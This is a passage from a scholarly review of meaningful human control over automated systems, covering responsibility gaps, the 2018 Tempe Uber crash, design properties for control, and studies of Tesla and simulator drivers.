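A shared reason can call for different actions from different people. The reason to prevent a crash requires an operator to brake and a designer to improve a sensor. One could object to the third premise on this ground, but this distinguishes people by their roles and abilities, which the tracing condition examines, so it does not restore the role of tracking. The problem also affects the many non-utilitarian philosophers who accept that at least some important reasons are agent-neutral, and the reason to avoid killing a pedestrian is a natural candidate.

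Veluwenkamp describes three possible responses to this problem. Supporters could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, but that would mean rejecting many widely held moral theories. They could define tracking in terms of motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, but they would lose the support of the philosophical theories of responsibility. Or they could accept that tracking does not determine who is responsible and leave that to tracing alone. He finds this option the most plausible, and it is also the simplest. Tracking would then test whether the system does what it should, and tracing would identify who is responsible for it.

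The change creates a problem for the idea of collective controllers. If tracking no longer assigns responsibility, a state does not become responsible for a car just because the car obeys its laws. To hold the state responsible, one would need to find officials who understood how their rules would make cars behave and knew they would have to answer for it.

### When driver, maker and state disagree

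The Williston highway is a useful test of the two readings because the parties' stated wishes differed. The driver set his speed to 74 mph, the manufacturer's manual ruled out automatic steering on that kind of road, and the state's speed limit was 65 mph.

On the motivating reading, an engineer has to consider three sets of wishes and rank the people who hold them. The two rules would put the state first, while a policy that favoured freedom would put the driver first. Whoever ranks highest has the most control over the car. An engineer can specify and test this fairly easily, since people can state their intentions and a car can record their instructions. But bad motives count as much as good ones. A manufacturer may allow its system on every road because that sells more cars, and a car that responds to this motive is to that extent under the manufacturer's control.

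On the normative reading, the junctions and the limits of the car's sensors were reasons to drive slowly and watch closely, or to switch Autopilot off, whatever anyone wanted. The driver, the manufacturer and the legislature could all be wrong about these facts or how much they matter. The state's speed limit still has some weight of its own, because drivers can predict one another better when they all follow the same rule. But an unjust curfew is not a good reason just because it is law, so a car that enforced it would fail the tracking condition.

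The normative reading therefore gives the better standard, but it is harder to build into a car. A car cannot directly detect what counts in favour of an action, so in practice it will follow someone's beliefs about good reasons. If a company supplies those beliefs, it can override its customers and say it is serving their true reasons. A public authority that consults drivers, residents and engineers before setting a rule has a better claim to decide, though it will sometimes be wrong too. Cars that always follow its rules would then all make the same mistake until somebody changed the rule.

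## Four kinds of responsibility gap (2021 onwards)

The tracing condition requires someone who understands a system and answers for it, but people answer for things in different ways. A driver may have to accept punishment for a crash, a doctor may have to explain a diagnosis to a patient, and a minister may have to justify a policy to parliament. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argued that automation can undermine each separately. Matthias and Sparrow had been concerned with blame, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci treated as one of four forms of responsibility, each with its own gap. They also denied that only learning machines cause these gaps, since a large organisation with fairly simple software can leave people just as unsure who is responsible.

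### Blame and explanation

Culpability is blameworthiness for doing wrong, based on what a person intended, knew or could control. A culpability gap arises when several people contribute to an avoidable harm and each has a good excuse. When an automated car crashes, they may include the driver, the carmaker, the firms that supplied the digital systems and the machine learning, and officials who set standards or license drivers. Perhaps none of them alone could have predicted the crash. Political scientists called this "the problem of many hands" long before the debate about AI. Learning systems make it worse, for the reasons Matthias gave.

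People who can expect to be excused have less reason to take care. Victims may find it harder to get compensation, and they have nobody they can fairly be angry with. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite the philosopher John Danaher's warning that people in this position may look for a scapegoat.

Moral accountability is the duty, in some circumstances, to explain one's reasons and actions to other people. The request for an explanation need not be an accusation; friends might ask why someone turned down a job. A gap opens when, for example, a doctor relies on a deep-learning system for a diagnosis and cannot tell the patient what the diagnosis is based on. Trade secrecy can have the same effect even if the software's makers understand how it works. The doctor also gets less practice in examining her own reasons. People tend to behave better when they expect to have to explain themselves, and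 this pressure weakens if "the system recommended it" becomes an acceptable reply.

### Why citizens need more than a culprit

Public accountability is a similar duty for people who hold public office. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take their definition from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. Officials and agencies have to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a parliament or a court. The forum can question them and pass judgement, and they may face consequences.

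Opaque algorithms are only one cause of this gap. In a traditional welfare office, a case officer met the applicant and had considerable discretion. Once an agency automates its decisions, much of that discretion passes to the programmers who translate the law into software and the analysts who handle the data. Citizens never meet these people, many of whom work for private contractors, and parliaments rarely question them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's research on American welfare systems, in which contractors could not or would not say why their software had made mistakes. Agencies also pass data to one another, so a citizen whose file contains an error may not know which agency to ask for a correction.

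Finding a culprit does not close this gap. Suppose an agency stops payments to 2,000 families because a programmer entered the wrong income limit, and then dismisses the programmer. The families know who made the mistake, but they still do not know why the agency let software stop payments without a check, and they cannot make anyone with the power to change this practice defend it. If the software had instead applied a harsh rule exactly as written, nobody would have made a mistake, but officials would still owe the public a justification. Public accountability depends on a lasting relationship between an institution and the people entitled to question it. This relationship lets citizens limit abuses of power and helps officials learn from failures.

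### Duties that nobody carries out

Active responsibility is the forward-looking form, a duty to promote certain shared goals and values and to prevent harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people can fail in this duty because they do not recognise it or because they are unable to fulfil it. A manager at a technology company, for example, may sincerely believe that she benefits the public by making life more comfortable, and that her products' effects on privacy or political freedom are not her concern. Soldiers with a new AI weapon may know that they must use it lawfully, but lack the training to do so or the strength to resist pressure from their superiors.

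One cause is that engineers work in networks of universities, companies and public bodies, and may be unsure whether their job is to seek truth, invent things or win customers. The harm is that accidents happen that someone had a duty to prevent.

Calling this a responsibility gap stretches the term. The manager is responsible for the effects of her products but does not act accordingly, and others may fairly blame her for that. Neglect of active responsibility is better understood as a cause of the other gaps, because people who never thought about a risk beforehand are less able to explain it afterwards.

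### Remedies that leave gaps open

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise remedies that deal with only one form of responsibility. No-fault compensation pays victims without blaming anyone, but a rich company can treat the payments as a running cost. Explainable AI may show how a program turned its inputs into an output, but perhaps only to specialists, and only after the accident. Such an explanation isn't always necessary, since a commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable weapon can be culpable even if nobody can explain its choice of target.

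They propose meaningful human control as a more complete remedy. Listing the people whose reasons a system should track means that more people may have to answer for it. For public decisions, tracing requires civil servants to be able to explain the system themselves rather than leave it to the contractor. Meeting both conditions would enable officials to account for a system, but only law and politics can oblige them to do so. An official who understands the software perfectly may still refuse to discuss it if no forum has the power to demand an explanation.

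### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with one employee in the driver's seat to supervise it. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software variously classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path.

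The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's developers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, so they had made it suppress braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. By the end of it, the car could no longer avoid Herzberg within the braking limits the developers had set, and they had not designed it to brake hard just to soften a collision. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator turned the wheel almost at the moment the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

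Santoni de Sio and Mecacci attribute the crash to a technical failure in the sensing system. But the system logged no sensor failures, and the NTSB concluded that its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. This matters for culpability because a sensor can break without anybody being at fault, whereas people at Uber chose how the software would treat a pedestrian and whether it would brake.

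The operator also had some control. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Phone records showed she was streaming a television programme. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and named her distraction as the probable cause. It described such distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber had given her a performance award. The company had removed the second operator from its cars and rarely reviewed the recordings that would have shown what the remaining operator was doing. The NTSB also listed contributing factors, including Uber's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and Herzberg's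 decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs.

Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci wrote in 2021 that the legal process had found her negligent and liable, but the case was still open. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment. The judge gave her three years' supervised probation, due to end in July 2026, and ordered her to pay restitution for the victims' economic losses, according to Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023). He left open whether the offence would count as a felony or a misdemeanour. It could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Her lawyers said that she had been looking at work messages on another phone while the programme played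 beside her. They also argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car alone, and the prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only".

Matthias's problem did not arise in Tempe, since several people could have foreseen this kind of accident. The one in the driver's seat was held criminally responsible.

The obstacles to moral accountability were also fairly ordinary. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci hold that Uber and the Arizona authorities owe Herzberg's relatives an explanation of the choices that put the car on the road. The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no input from her for 19 minutes. Once investigators had the data, they were able to reconstruct the software's classifications to a tenth of a second. This helped explain the death but came too late to help the operator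 anticipate what the car would do.

The public accountability gap was wider. Arizona had allowed the tests partly to attract technology companies, and it had no procedure for approving them on safety grounds. Twenty months after the crash, the NTSB found that the state still had none. The NTSB partly filled the role of Bovens's forum by asking questions and passing judgement, and it presented its findings to a Senate committee, but it could only recommend changes. The governor stopped Uber's tests, which punished the company, but neither that nor the operator's conviction required the state to defend its own policy.

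Uber's neglect of active responsibility is clearest in the decisions it later reversed. It had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the Uber system was driving, because the two radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road, assuming that its sensors worked ideally. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's braking available during tests, kept the record of an object's movements when the system reclassified it, and put a second operator back in the car. Few of these changes required a scientific advance. The NTSB pointed to Uber's lack of risk assessment and of staff with a background in safety management.

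### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people who work with automated systems to the front of a car, which crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame, even if that operator had little control over what happened, and the technology keeps its reputation. Her cases include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to deal with a confusing emergency.

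The Tempe operator fits this description only in part. She could have watched the road, so she was not merely a scapegoat. But Uber had given her a task that people are known to perform badly, and then removed the colleague who might have noticed that she wasn't watching.

Experiments suggest that the public judges such cases much as the prosecutors did. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One drove and the other could intervene, and each could be a human or a machine. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine shared control and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

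Beckers and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, tested whether people take the driver's abilities into account when assigning responsibility for a crash. They asked members of the public to divide responsibility among the driver, the vehicle and its manufacturer. Participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still held the driver primarily responsible.

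Juries may do better than people judging an imaginary crash, who have no evidence to examine and nobody's liberty at stake. But the result of Beckers and colleagues is still troubling, because the participants recognized the driver's difficulty and blamed the driver anyway. It also shows that one cannot tell whether a system is under meaningful human control by asking whether the public would blame someone, since the public may readily blame a driver who had a second to react. For this reason, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that tracing must prevent scapegoating as well as impunity.

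### Doubts about the gaps

Some philosophers think the problem is exaggerated. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compared autonomous weapons to bridges, which occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. They argue that if society sets a strict limit on failures and engineers meet it, an accident for which nobody is to blame is not an injustice. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some culpability gaps are tolerable. But they object that nobody yet knows what reasonable precautions are for a system whose behaviour emerges from data and many contributors, and that Simpson and Müller's limit, "as low as technologically feasible", encourages engineers to set it themselves. For similar reasons, English courts have become less willing to let doctors alone decide what counts as negligent medicine. Even if Simpson and Müller are right, meaningful human control still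 matters before an accident, because someone must decide who sets the limit and who checks it.

Daniel Tigard went further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). People hold one another responsible in several ways: by judging what an act reveals about someone, by demanding reasons and by imposing sanctions. Tigard argued that if one of these does not suit a case involving AI, another will, so responsibility does not disappear. This is a good answer to the claim that a learning machine leaves nobody responsible in any sense. It is less convincing against the four gaps, because one form of responsibility cannot replace another. The Tempe conviction was a sanction, but it gave citizens no reasons for Arizona's policy. On Tigard's view, meaningful human control would help ensure that each person can answer in the way that suits their role, but responsibility would not depend on it.

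*Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, by Peter Königs, challenges pessimists to say exactly when gaps occur and why they would be bad. The Tempe case supports the first challenge, since an apparent gap in blame can turn out to be a reluctance to look beyond the operator. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci can reply to the second that people take less care when they expect to be excused, though this is as untested as the similar argument for tracing.

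Danaher argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he considered choices in which every option sacrifices something important. Suppose a hospital has one intensive care bed and two patients who will die without it. Doctors can pretend that the choice is easy, bear the burden of making it, or pass that burden to someone else. Each of these has drawbacks. Danaher argued that a machine could make the choice with less harm, because it doesn't suffer, but that society gets this benefit only if it accepts that nobody is fully responsible for the result.

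His argument is persuasive about the distress of the doctor on duty. But somebody must still decide beforehand whether the machine should favour the younger patient or the one who arrived first, and the family of the patient who dies may fairly ask for the reasons. People can therefore be relieved of blame and still have a duty to explain. The argument also applies only to tragic choices, and Uber's decision about whether to keep a second operator was not one. Under meaningful human control, people would settle in advance which decisions they may hand over in this way, and someone would be accountable for where the line is drawn.

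In *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued that there are no responsibility gaps, because a harm caused by a machine is either blameless, which leaves no blame to assign, or the indirect fault of designers, manufacturers or regulators. They proposed replacing the concept with that of a control gap, which they saw as the real danger. A control gap exists when a machine poses more risk than is morally acceptable because its control falls short of the guidance control it should imitate. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio had used the term more narrowly, for the Tesla that neither its driver nor its software was steering to safety.

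This proposal suits the Tempe case well because it directs attention to a car that could not anticipate a woman crossing the road, and to the people who released it in that state. Tracking would also still have a clear use, as a standard for how machines should behave. But Hindriks and Veluwenkamp need tracing too, because indirect blame is fair only if a designer or regulator knew enough to have acted differently. Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and people who walk along a test route have a stake in that decision. Public accountability therefore remains an issue even if everyone at fault is easy to identify.

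In medicine, Nyholm, Lang and a colleague took nearly the opposite view in 2023. They argued that opaque diagnostic systems do create responsibility gaps, and that doctors, developers and others should close them by voluntarily accepting some responsibility for harms that are not strictly their fault. A hospital, for example, could promise to explain and make amends for any error its software makes. But the least scrupulous company has the most reason not to volunteer. The proposal would still be useful for harms that remain after people have done what they can to control a system.

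*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current notion of a responsibility gap defective and divides it into epistemic responsibility gaps, in which people cannot tell who is responsible, and control misalignments, in which the people who ought to have control do not have it. Abbink and colleagues' 2024 definition, that responsibility is "inherently difficult to attribute", does not make clear which is meant. The two problems need different remedies. Better records and clearer roles help investigators find out who was responsible, as the car's data did in Tempe. But records would not have corrected the control misalignment there. Uber's managers decided how the car would brake, then relied on one employee to compensate for its limits with a fifth of a second's warning.

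## Design properties and measurements (2019 to 2026)

Engineers who want to avoid a control misalignment like Uber's cannot build "tracking" or "tracing" directly. In *Meaningful human control*, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and twelve colleagues at Delft turned these two conditions into four properties that a development team can work on. Other researchers mapped everyone who might control a system, or asked drivers how much control they felt they had.

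### Four properties and a hiring system

The Delft group, which included engineers, designers and philosophers, found the properties by brainstorming. They took meaningful human control as the goal and the two conditions as the working principle, then collected possible solutions and sorted them into themes. They illustrated the result with an automated car and with software for selecting job applicants. The hiring software is instructive because nobody has to react in a split second, and the people it affects most never operate it.

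In this scenario, applicants record video answers to the employer's questions. Software analyses their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice, and scores them on traits such as creativity and conscientiousness. Its developers trained it on interviews with the company's current employees and on those employees' annual performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software lists the applicants who go through to the next round. Applicants do not see their scores, and neither they nor the employer gets an explanation. The employer wants to save money and make the workforce more diverse, and believes software is less prone to discriminate.

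The first property is an explicit domain. Carmakers already define an operational design domain for driving automation, which specifies the roads, weather and traffic it can handle. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues extend this to a moral operational design domain, which also covers what the system ought to do and whose moral reasons apply. For example, a hammer can injure someone, but only driving nails is within its moral domain. Designers have to define this domain and keep the system inside it. This mainly helps tracking, since a system can hardly respond to the relevant reasons if nobody has identified them. It also helps tracing, because it makes designers and users aware of the moral effects of what they do.

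In the hiring case, the employer has reasons to reduce discrimination and attract more applicants, while applicants have an interest in deciding how they present themselves. The software can score any recording, but it may be wrong to score someone with a stammer or a partly paralysed face. The employer could let such applicants ask for a human interviewer. Engineers know how to enforce simple limits. A geofence keeps a drone out of an area, and flight envelope protection stops a pilot from commanding an aircraft beyond its limits. A rule against discrimination has no such clear boundary. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention statistical guarantees about outcomes, but doubt that these would hold in practice. They expect the boundaries of the moral domain to stay blurred, so people must decide when the system may depart from it, and whether to use it at all.

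The second property, compatible representations, also serves tracking. People and software need matching pictures of the task, the situation and each other's abilities. Without them, a driver may believe the car is in control while its software treats the driver as being in control. For the hiring software, the crucial idea is competence. The software measures creativity by whatever in a face or voice went with good reviews among the current staff. If managers gave better reviews to people who talk quickly, fast talkers will score well. An employer who hoped for a more varied workforce could end up with more people like its current staff, even though the software was working exactly as built.

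The third property concerns ability, authority and responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt the rule "responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability" from Frank Flemisch and other researchers on human–machine cooperation. A person should answer only for what they have the authority to control, and should have authority only over what they are able to control. Software can have ability and authority, but only people have responsibility.

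Suppose 400 people apply and 40 pass. The manager has the authority to set the pass mark and to hire whomever she likes. But she receives 40 names without reasons, so she cannot tell when the software has rejected a good applicant. Her responsibility for the 360 rejections therefore exceeds her ability to check them. A button for overruling the software would make little difference, but a random sample of the rejected recordings would help.

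Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues don't assign this property to either condition. It fits best with tracing, because it would rule out a designer who understands a system but has no authority over it after leaving the company.

Finally, what the system does must be explicitly linked to people who are aware of their moral responsibility. This property supports tracing. Whoever sets the pass mark should know that they are making a moral decision about the applicants, even though software carries it out. A rejected applicant's complaint should also lead quickly to the decisions behind the rejection, such as the pass mark, the choice of training data and the purchase of the software, so the company would have to log those decisions when it makes them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that this property may require more than the original tracing condition did, but they think nobody could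 otherwise check whether the condition holds.

They claim that a system must have all four properties, at least to some degree, to be under meaningful human control, though having all four may not be enough. They do not say how much of each property is needed.

The group judged all four properties necessary but did not test this. The demand for explicitness is the easiest to doubt, because a conscientious employer could select staff fairly without writing down a moral domain. The best reply is that tracking has to be demonstrable, and outsiders can hardly check a system against reasons that nobody has recorded. A written domain can still be a bad one. An employer could explicitly list its own reasons but leave out the applicants' interest in how they present themselves. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call for an inclusive process to prevent this, so the property depends on who takes part.

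### Calvert's framework

Designers therefore need a way to find the relevant people. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) offers one intended for any autonomous technology. Calvert, who studies transport at Delft, thought the many attempts to apply the concept were diverging. He reviewed work on weapons, driving and healthcare, compared meaningful human control with related ideas such as certification and contestable AI, and derived nine principles. Most restate or extend the existing theory. He regards redundancy, meaning built-in safeguards for when part of the system fails, as new to it.

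The framework arranges people, organisations and surroundings by their proximity to the technology:

- **Closest to it** are the technology and its user, who control its operation together, and sometimes a remote supervisor.
- **At the next level** are the designers and manufacturers, the training of users, and the physical and human environment in which the technology works.
- **Furthest away** are government, regulators and society.

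Arrows between these parts show who can influence whom and how the system changes over time. In what Calvert calls explicit distal updating, someone further away decides on a change, such as a software update, a new rule or a training course. Implicit proximal updating happens during use, as the user gains experience or software learns from past events.

His own example is software that helps doctors diagnose patients. A designer would begin by placing each part of the system at its level. The doctor and the software are closest, followed by the supplier and the hospital's training programme, and then the bodies that approve medical devices. The designer would then ask what each party can control, what it knows, and how it could bring about change. To satisfy tracing, someone has to settle whether the doctor, the hospital or the supplier is ultimately responsible for a diagnosis. The designer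 also has to define points of intervention, such as requiring a doctor to approve each diagnosis before treatment and alerting the doctor when the software's confidence is low. Doctors, hospital managers, regulators and patient groups would then review the plan, and the designer would revise it.

This exercise would be useful to a company that had considered only the doctor and the screen. Uber, for instance, would have learned from it that nobody at the state level was examining its tests. But the framework identifies who could exercise control, and a company could complete it without finding out whether anyone does. Calvert reports no data from a system designed this way. He also leaves most of tracking to others, because he considers how software follows human reasons a matter for its detailed technical design.

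His account of proximal updating is too optimistic. He expects users to become more capable of control as they gain experience, but the operator in Tempe seems to have learned from hers that she could usually look away. Software that learns in use may also become harder to predict even as it performs better, as Matthias warned. Designers should treat both kinds of learning as changes that somebody has to check.

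Earlier frameworks were narrower. In 2019, Daniël Heikoop and colleagues proposed a quantitative framework that concentrated on how people behave with automated driving systems. Calvert and colleagues later developed a cascade model, which scores how far each person involved with an automated car can exert meaningful control. The score can be used to compare two designs, which Calvert's diagram does not allow. But the score would be misleading if the engineers' knowledge could make up for the driver's ignorance, because the same person has to understand the system and answer for it.

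Steven Umbrello's 2021 two-level approach to weapons combined the control that armed forces exercise through planning and operations with the control that designers build in. According to Calvert, Ilse Verdiesen and colleagues divide the oversight of weapons into technical, sociotechnical and governance layers and examine each before, during and after deployment, which gives nine blocks. Their scheme makes it harder to overlook the inquiry after deployment, but Calvert's better accommodates the people who can change a system while it is in service.

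### Interviews with Tesla drivers

These frameworks set out what control should look like but contain little about the people who are supposed to have it. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, looked for evidence in existing interviews with people testing Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" Beta, which drivers must supervise constantly. Interviewers had recruited 103 testers through social media and questioned them over Zoom, and 99 of the interviews were usable.

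A program searched the transcripts for passages where a word about driving, such as "brake", appeared near a word about safety or trust, such as "relax" or "rely". The researchers then read each passage and judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted at that moment, which they treated as tracking, and whether the driver felt safe or trusted the car. They reported the results separately for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane, and these add up to 125 passages.

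| What the driver expressed | Car did what the driver wanted | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 41 | 13 |
| Felt unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusted the car | 22 | 2 |
| Lacked trust in the car | 1 | 9 |

In every passage where drivers felt unsafe, the car had failed to do what they wanted. This is weaker evidence of a link than it seems, because the researchers used the same few words to judge both whether the driver felt unsafe and whether the car had failed. A driver who complains that the car slams on the brakes near a pedestrian is both describing a failure and expressing distrust. A fairer test would compare what drivers said with recordings of what their cars did, which Suryana and colleagues recommend for future work.

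In 13 passages, drivers felt safe although the car had not done what they wanted. One driver felt very safe because they almost always kept a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking. The driver and car together responded well, but only because the driver was making up for the car. Another driver described the car moving into a lane that did not look faster but turned out to be faster ten seconds later. The researchers counted this as a failure of tracking because the car had not acted as the driver expected. But if the driver's more distal reason was to get ahead, the car had served it better than the driver would have. A method that compares each manoeuvre with the driver's expectation cannot distinguish a car that does not respond to its driver from one that has better information.

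The participants were volunteers in one company's test programme, who may well be more enthusiastic than other drivers. Searching for fixed words will also have missed people who made the same point differently. The study counted only the driver's own wishes about the manoeuvre as reasons, so a car that broke the speed limit at the driver's request would have scored as a success.

### The motorcyclist in the simulator

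In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tried to connect what drivers feel with what they do. The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, came from the student and research community in Delft. They wore virtual reality headsets and drove along a rural road, repeatedly overtaking slower traffic while other vehicles approached. They had only a steering wheel, because the car kept to 50 kilometres per hour by itself.

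The researchers compared two ways of dividing the steering. Under haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel continuously, and the driver can feel how the automation is steering. Under traded control, the automation steers until the driver pushes hard enough to switch it off, and it gradually resumes once the driver has eased off for more than a second. After one drive without automation, each participant made four drives in each mode. At some point in every automated drive, the car headed for a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect the rider, and would have crashed if the driver had not intervened. The researchers had told participants that the system might make such mistakes and that they would have to step in if it did.

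After each drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five came from the Delft properties: that they had sufficient control, that the car understood their intentions, that they understood the car, that they and the car were working together, and that they felt responsible. The other two were about safety and trust. The researchers also measured reaction times, steering forces, the number of takeovers and how close the car came to the motorcyclist.

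The researchers had predicted 15 links between these measurements and the ratings for control, understanding, cooperation and responsibility. The data confirmed one. The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other on the wheel, the less the driver felt that the car had understood them. Drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure reported more control, which was statistically significant but the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

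George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction needs a bigger correction, which may make drivers feel more in charge. They also consider complacency, where people who feel in control pay less attention. They think the comparison between the modes is evidence against this, because shared control brought both faster reactions and higher ratings for control. But their statistical model already accounted for the mode, so drivers could still have become complacent within each one. Under either explanation, a designer who relied only on the ratings might prefer the drives in which people reacted late.

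Shared control did better on several measures. Drivers reacted sooner, kept a longer time to collision with the motorcyclist, used less peak force and intervened more often. Some of these differences may come from the measurements, because the researchers timed reactions from the onset of opposing forces on the wheel in one mode and from the driver's gain of authority in the other, and also counted takeovers differently. Drivers also rated shared control higher for control, understanding the car and working together. These comparisons were exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for the large number of tests, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

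Participants gave high ratings for responsibility under both shared and traded control. In their written answers, however, one participant reported feeling less responsible under shared control because it forced them into certain moves, and another felt less responsible under traded control because they were physically disengaged from the wheel. If other drivers respond similarly, an assistant that pushes too hard and one that takes over completely could both weaken drivers' sense of responsibility.

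George and colleagues present the study as a trial of their method and make no claim about drivers in general. The sample was small and young, nobody could get hurt, and the automated drives lasted less than a quarter of an hour in total, too short to show how habits form over weeks. The human was always better than the automation at the critical moment, so the study could not show what happens when the car brakes for something the driver has missed. It also measured each idea with only one or two questions. A rating for "responsible" could mean feeling obliged to watch the road, expecting blame or believing that one had caused the outcome.

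### Measuring control over a firefighting robot

George and colleagues took their combination of questionnaires and objective measures from research on robots. In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) considered teams in which people and a robot reallocate tasks as the situation changes. Designers of such teams had no agreed way to check whether people kept meaningful control, so the researchers held a focus group with five experts to explore how to quantify it.

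According to George and colleagues, the approach quantifies control in a computer-based firefighting game and concentrates on the tracing condition. Its main lesson is that asking people how they felt is valuable but insufficient, and that objective measures are needed to verify that the system supports control. Five experts can propose sensible measures but cannot show that the measures work. A game with a limited set of separate actions is also much simpler than a burning building. Because the method leaves tracking out, a robot could score well on tracing even if its behaviour did not respond to the reasons that matter.

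### Felt control, actual control and fair blame

The simulator car followed a path that the researchers had recorded in advance, so it could not adapt to participants, and those who felt that it understood them were mistaken. George and colleagues acknowledge this, and observe that careful tuning of the steering may be enough to make drivers feel understood. That is useful for making a car pleasant to drive, but they also suggest that manufacturers could use such assessments as evidence when applying for vehicle approval. This is worrying because a company could raise its ratings by softening the steering, without making the car respond to any additional reasons. An approval authority would need separate evidence of responsiveness.

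The opposite error also occurs. Only one Tesla driver lacked trust even though the car had done what was wanted. This driver thought the car could probably brake faster than a person, but remained uneasy because the system still required the driver to judge each situation. That unease was reasonable, and a better braking system would not have removed it.

Drivers can also feel responsible when it would be unfair to hold them responsible. The participants in Delft accepted responsibility for a car that steered at a motorcyclist, apparently because the researchers had told them it was theirs. Drivers seem as ready to hold themselves responsible as observers were in the experiments on blame. A manufacturer could therefore satisfy the wording of the fourth property, that someone is aware of their responsibility, just by displaying a warning when the car starts. The third property makes the responsibility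 fair, and testing it requires facts about the driver's ability, such as how many seconds they had, whether they could see the hazard, and whether anyone had trained them to deal with it.

Researchers have barely measured tracking itself. Because tracking concerns what a system would do if the reasons were different, an experiment has to change a reason and keep everything else as similar as possible. Researchers could put a motorcyclist in the car's path on one drive and an empty cardboard box on another, or give the driver an urgent reason to arrive early, and see whether the car's behavior changed appropriately. None of these studies did this. The interview study recorded whether a car happened to do what its driver wanted, and the simulator study deliberately used automation that could not respond. Neither study tried to measure whether a car responds to good reasons that the driver doesn't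 have in mind.

Measurements of tracing are mostly missing for the people who design and configure a system. George and colleagues asked drivers whether they understood the car and felt responsible, but not whether anyone could trace the car's actions back to human decisions, partly because that was hard to measure in their experiment. They also didn't ask about the moral domain, which was identical in both modes. Researchers could study these things without a simulator. They could ask the engineer who is supposed to understand a system what it will do in twenty situations, then compare the answers with trials. They could also give an outside investigator a rejected job application and time how long it takes to find out who chose the pass mark and why.

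Both driving studies looked only at the driver, a limit that their researchers acknowledge. The motorcyclist in the simulator was at greater risk than anyone in the car, but the drivers' ratings don't measure whether the car served a rider's interests. Studying regulators or the public would require different methods, since they influence a car through rules, purchases and protests that take years to have an effect.

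## From control over machines to society's control over automation (2018 to 2024)

Most of the theory so far deals with one system at a time, such as a car, a weapon or a program that sorts job applications. From 2018 onwards, some of the same philosophers also applied it to whole societies. They hoped that a society could direct its automation somewhat as a responsible person directs a machine. The goal is social control over technology, which is a society's ability to use its institutions to direct how technology develops and how people use it. Many thinkers doubted that societies have this ability long before anyone spoke of meaningful human control.

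### Technological determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology is the main force shaping social life and follows its own course. Its most famous expression is Karl Marx's 1847 line that the hand-mill produces a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill one with industrial capitalists. Abbink and colleagues point out that scholars still disagree about whether Marx was a determinist. Rapid industrialisation and the fear of nuclear war strengthened the idea in the twentieth century, since individuals' goodwill seemed to make little difference to either.

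Abbink and colleagues present the debate about determinism as a second source of meaningful human control, alongside the free will debate. Each discovery about genes or the brain can seem to give people a new excuse for what they do, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called "creeping exculpation". Technological determinism gives governments and companies a similar excuse, because nobody can fairly blame them for a change that would have happened anyway.

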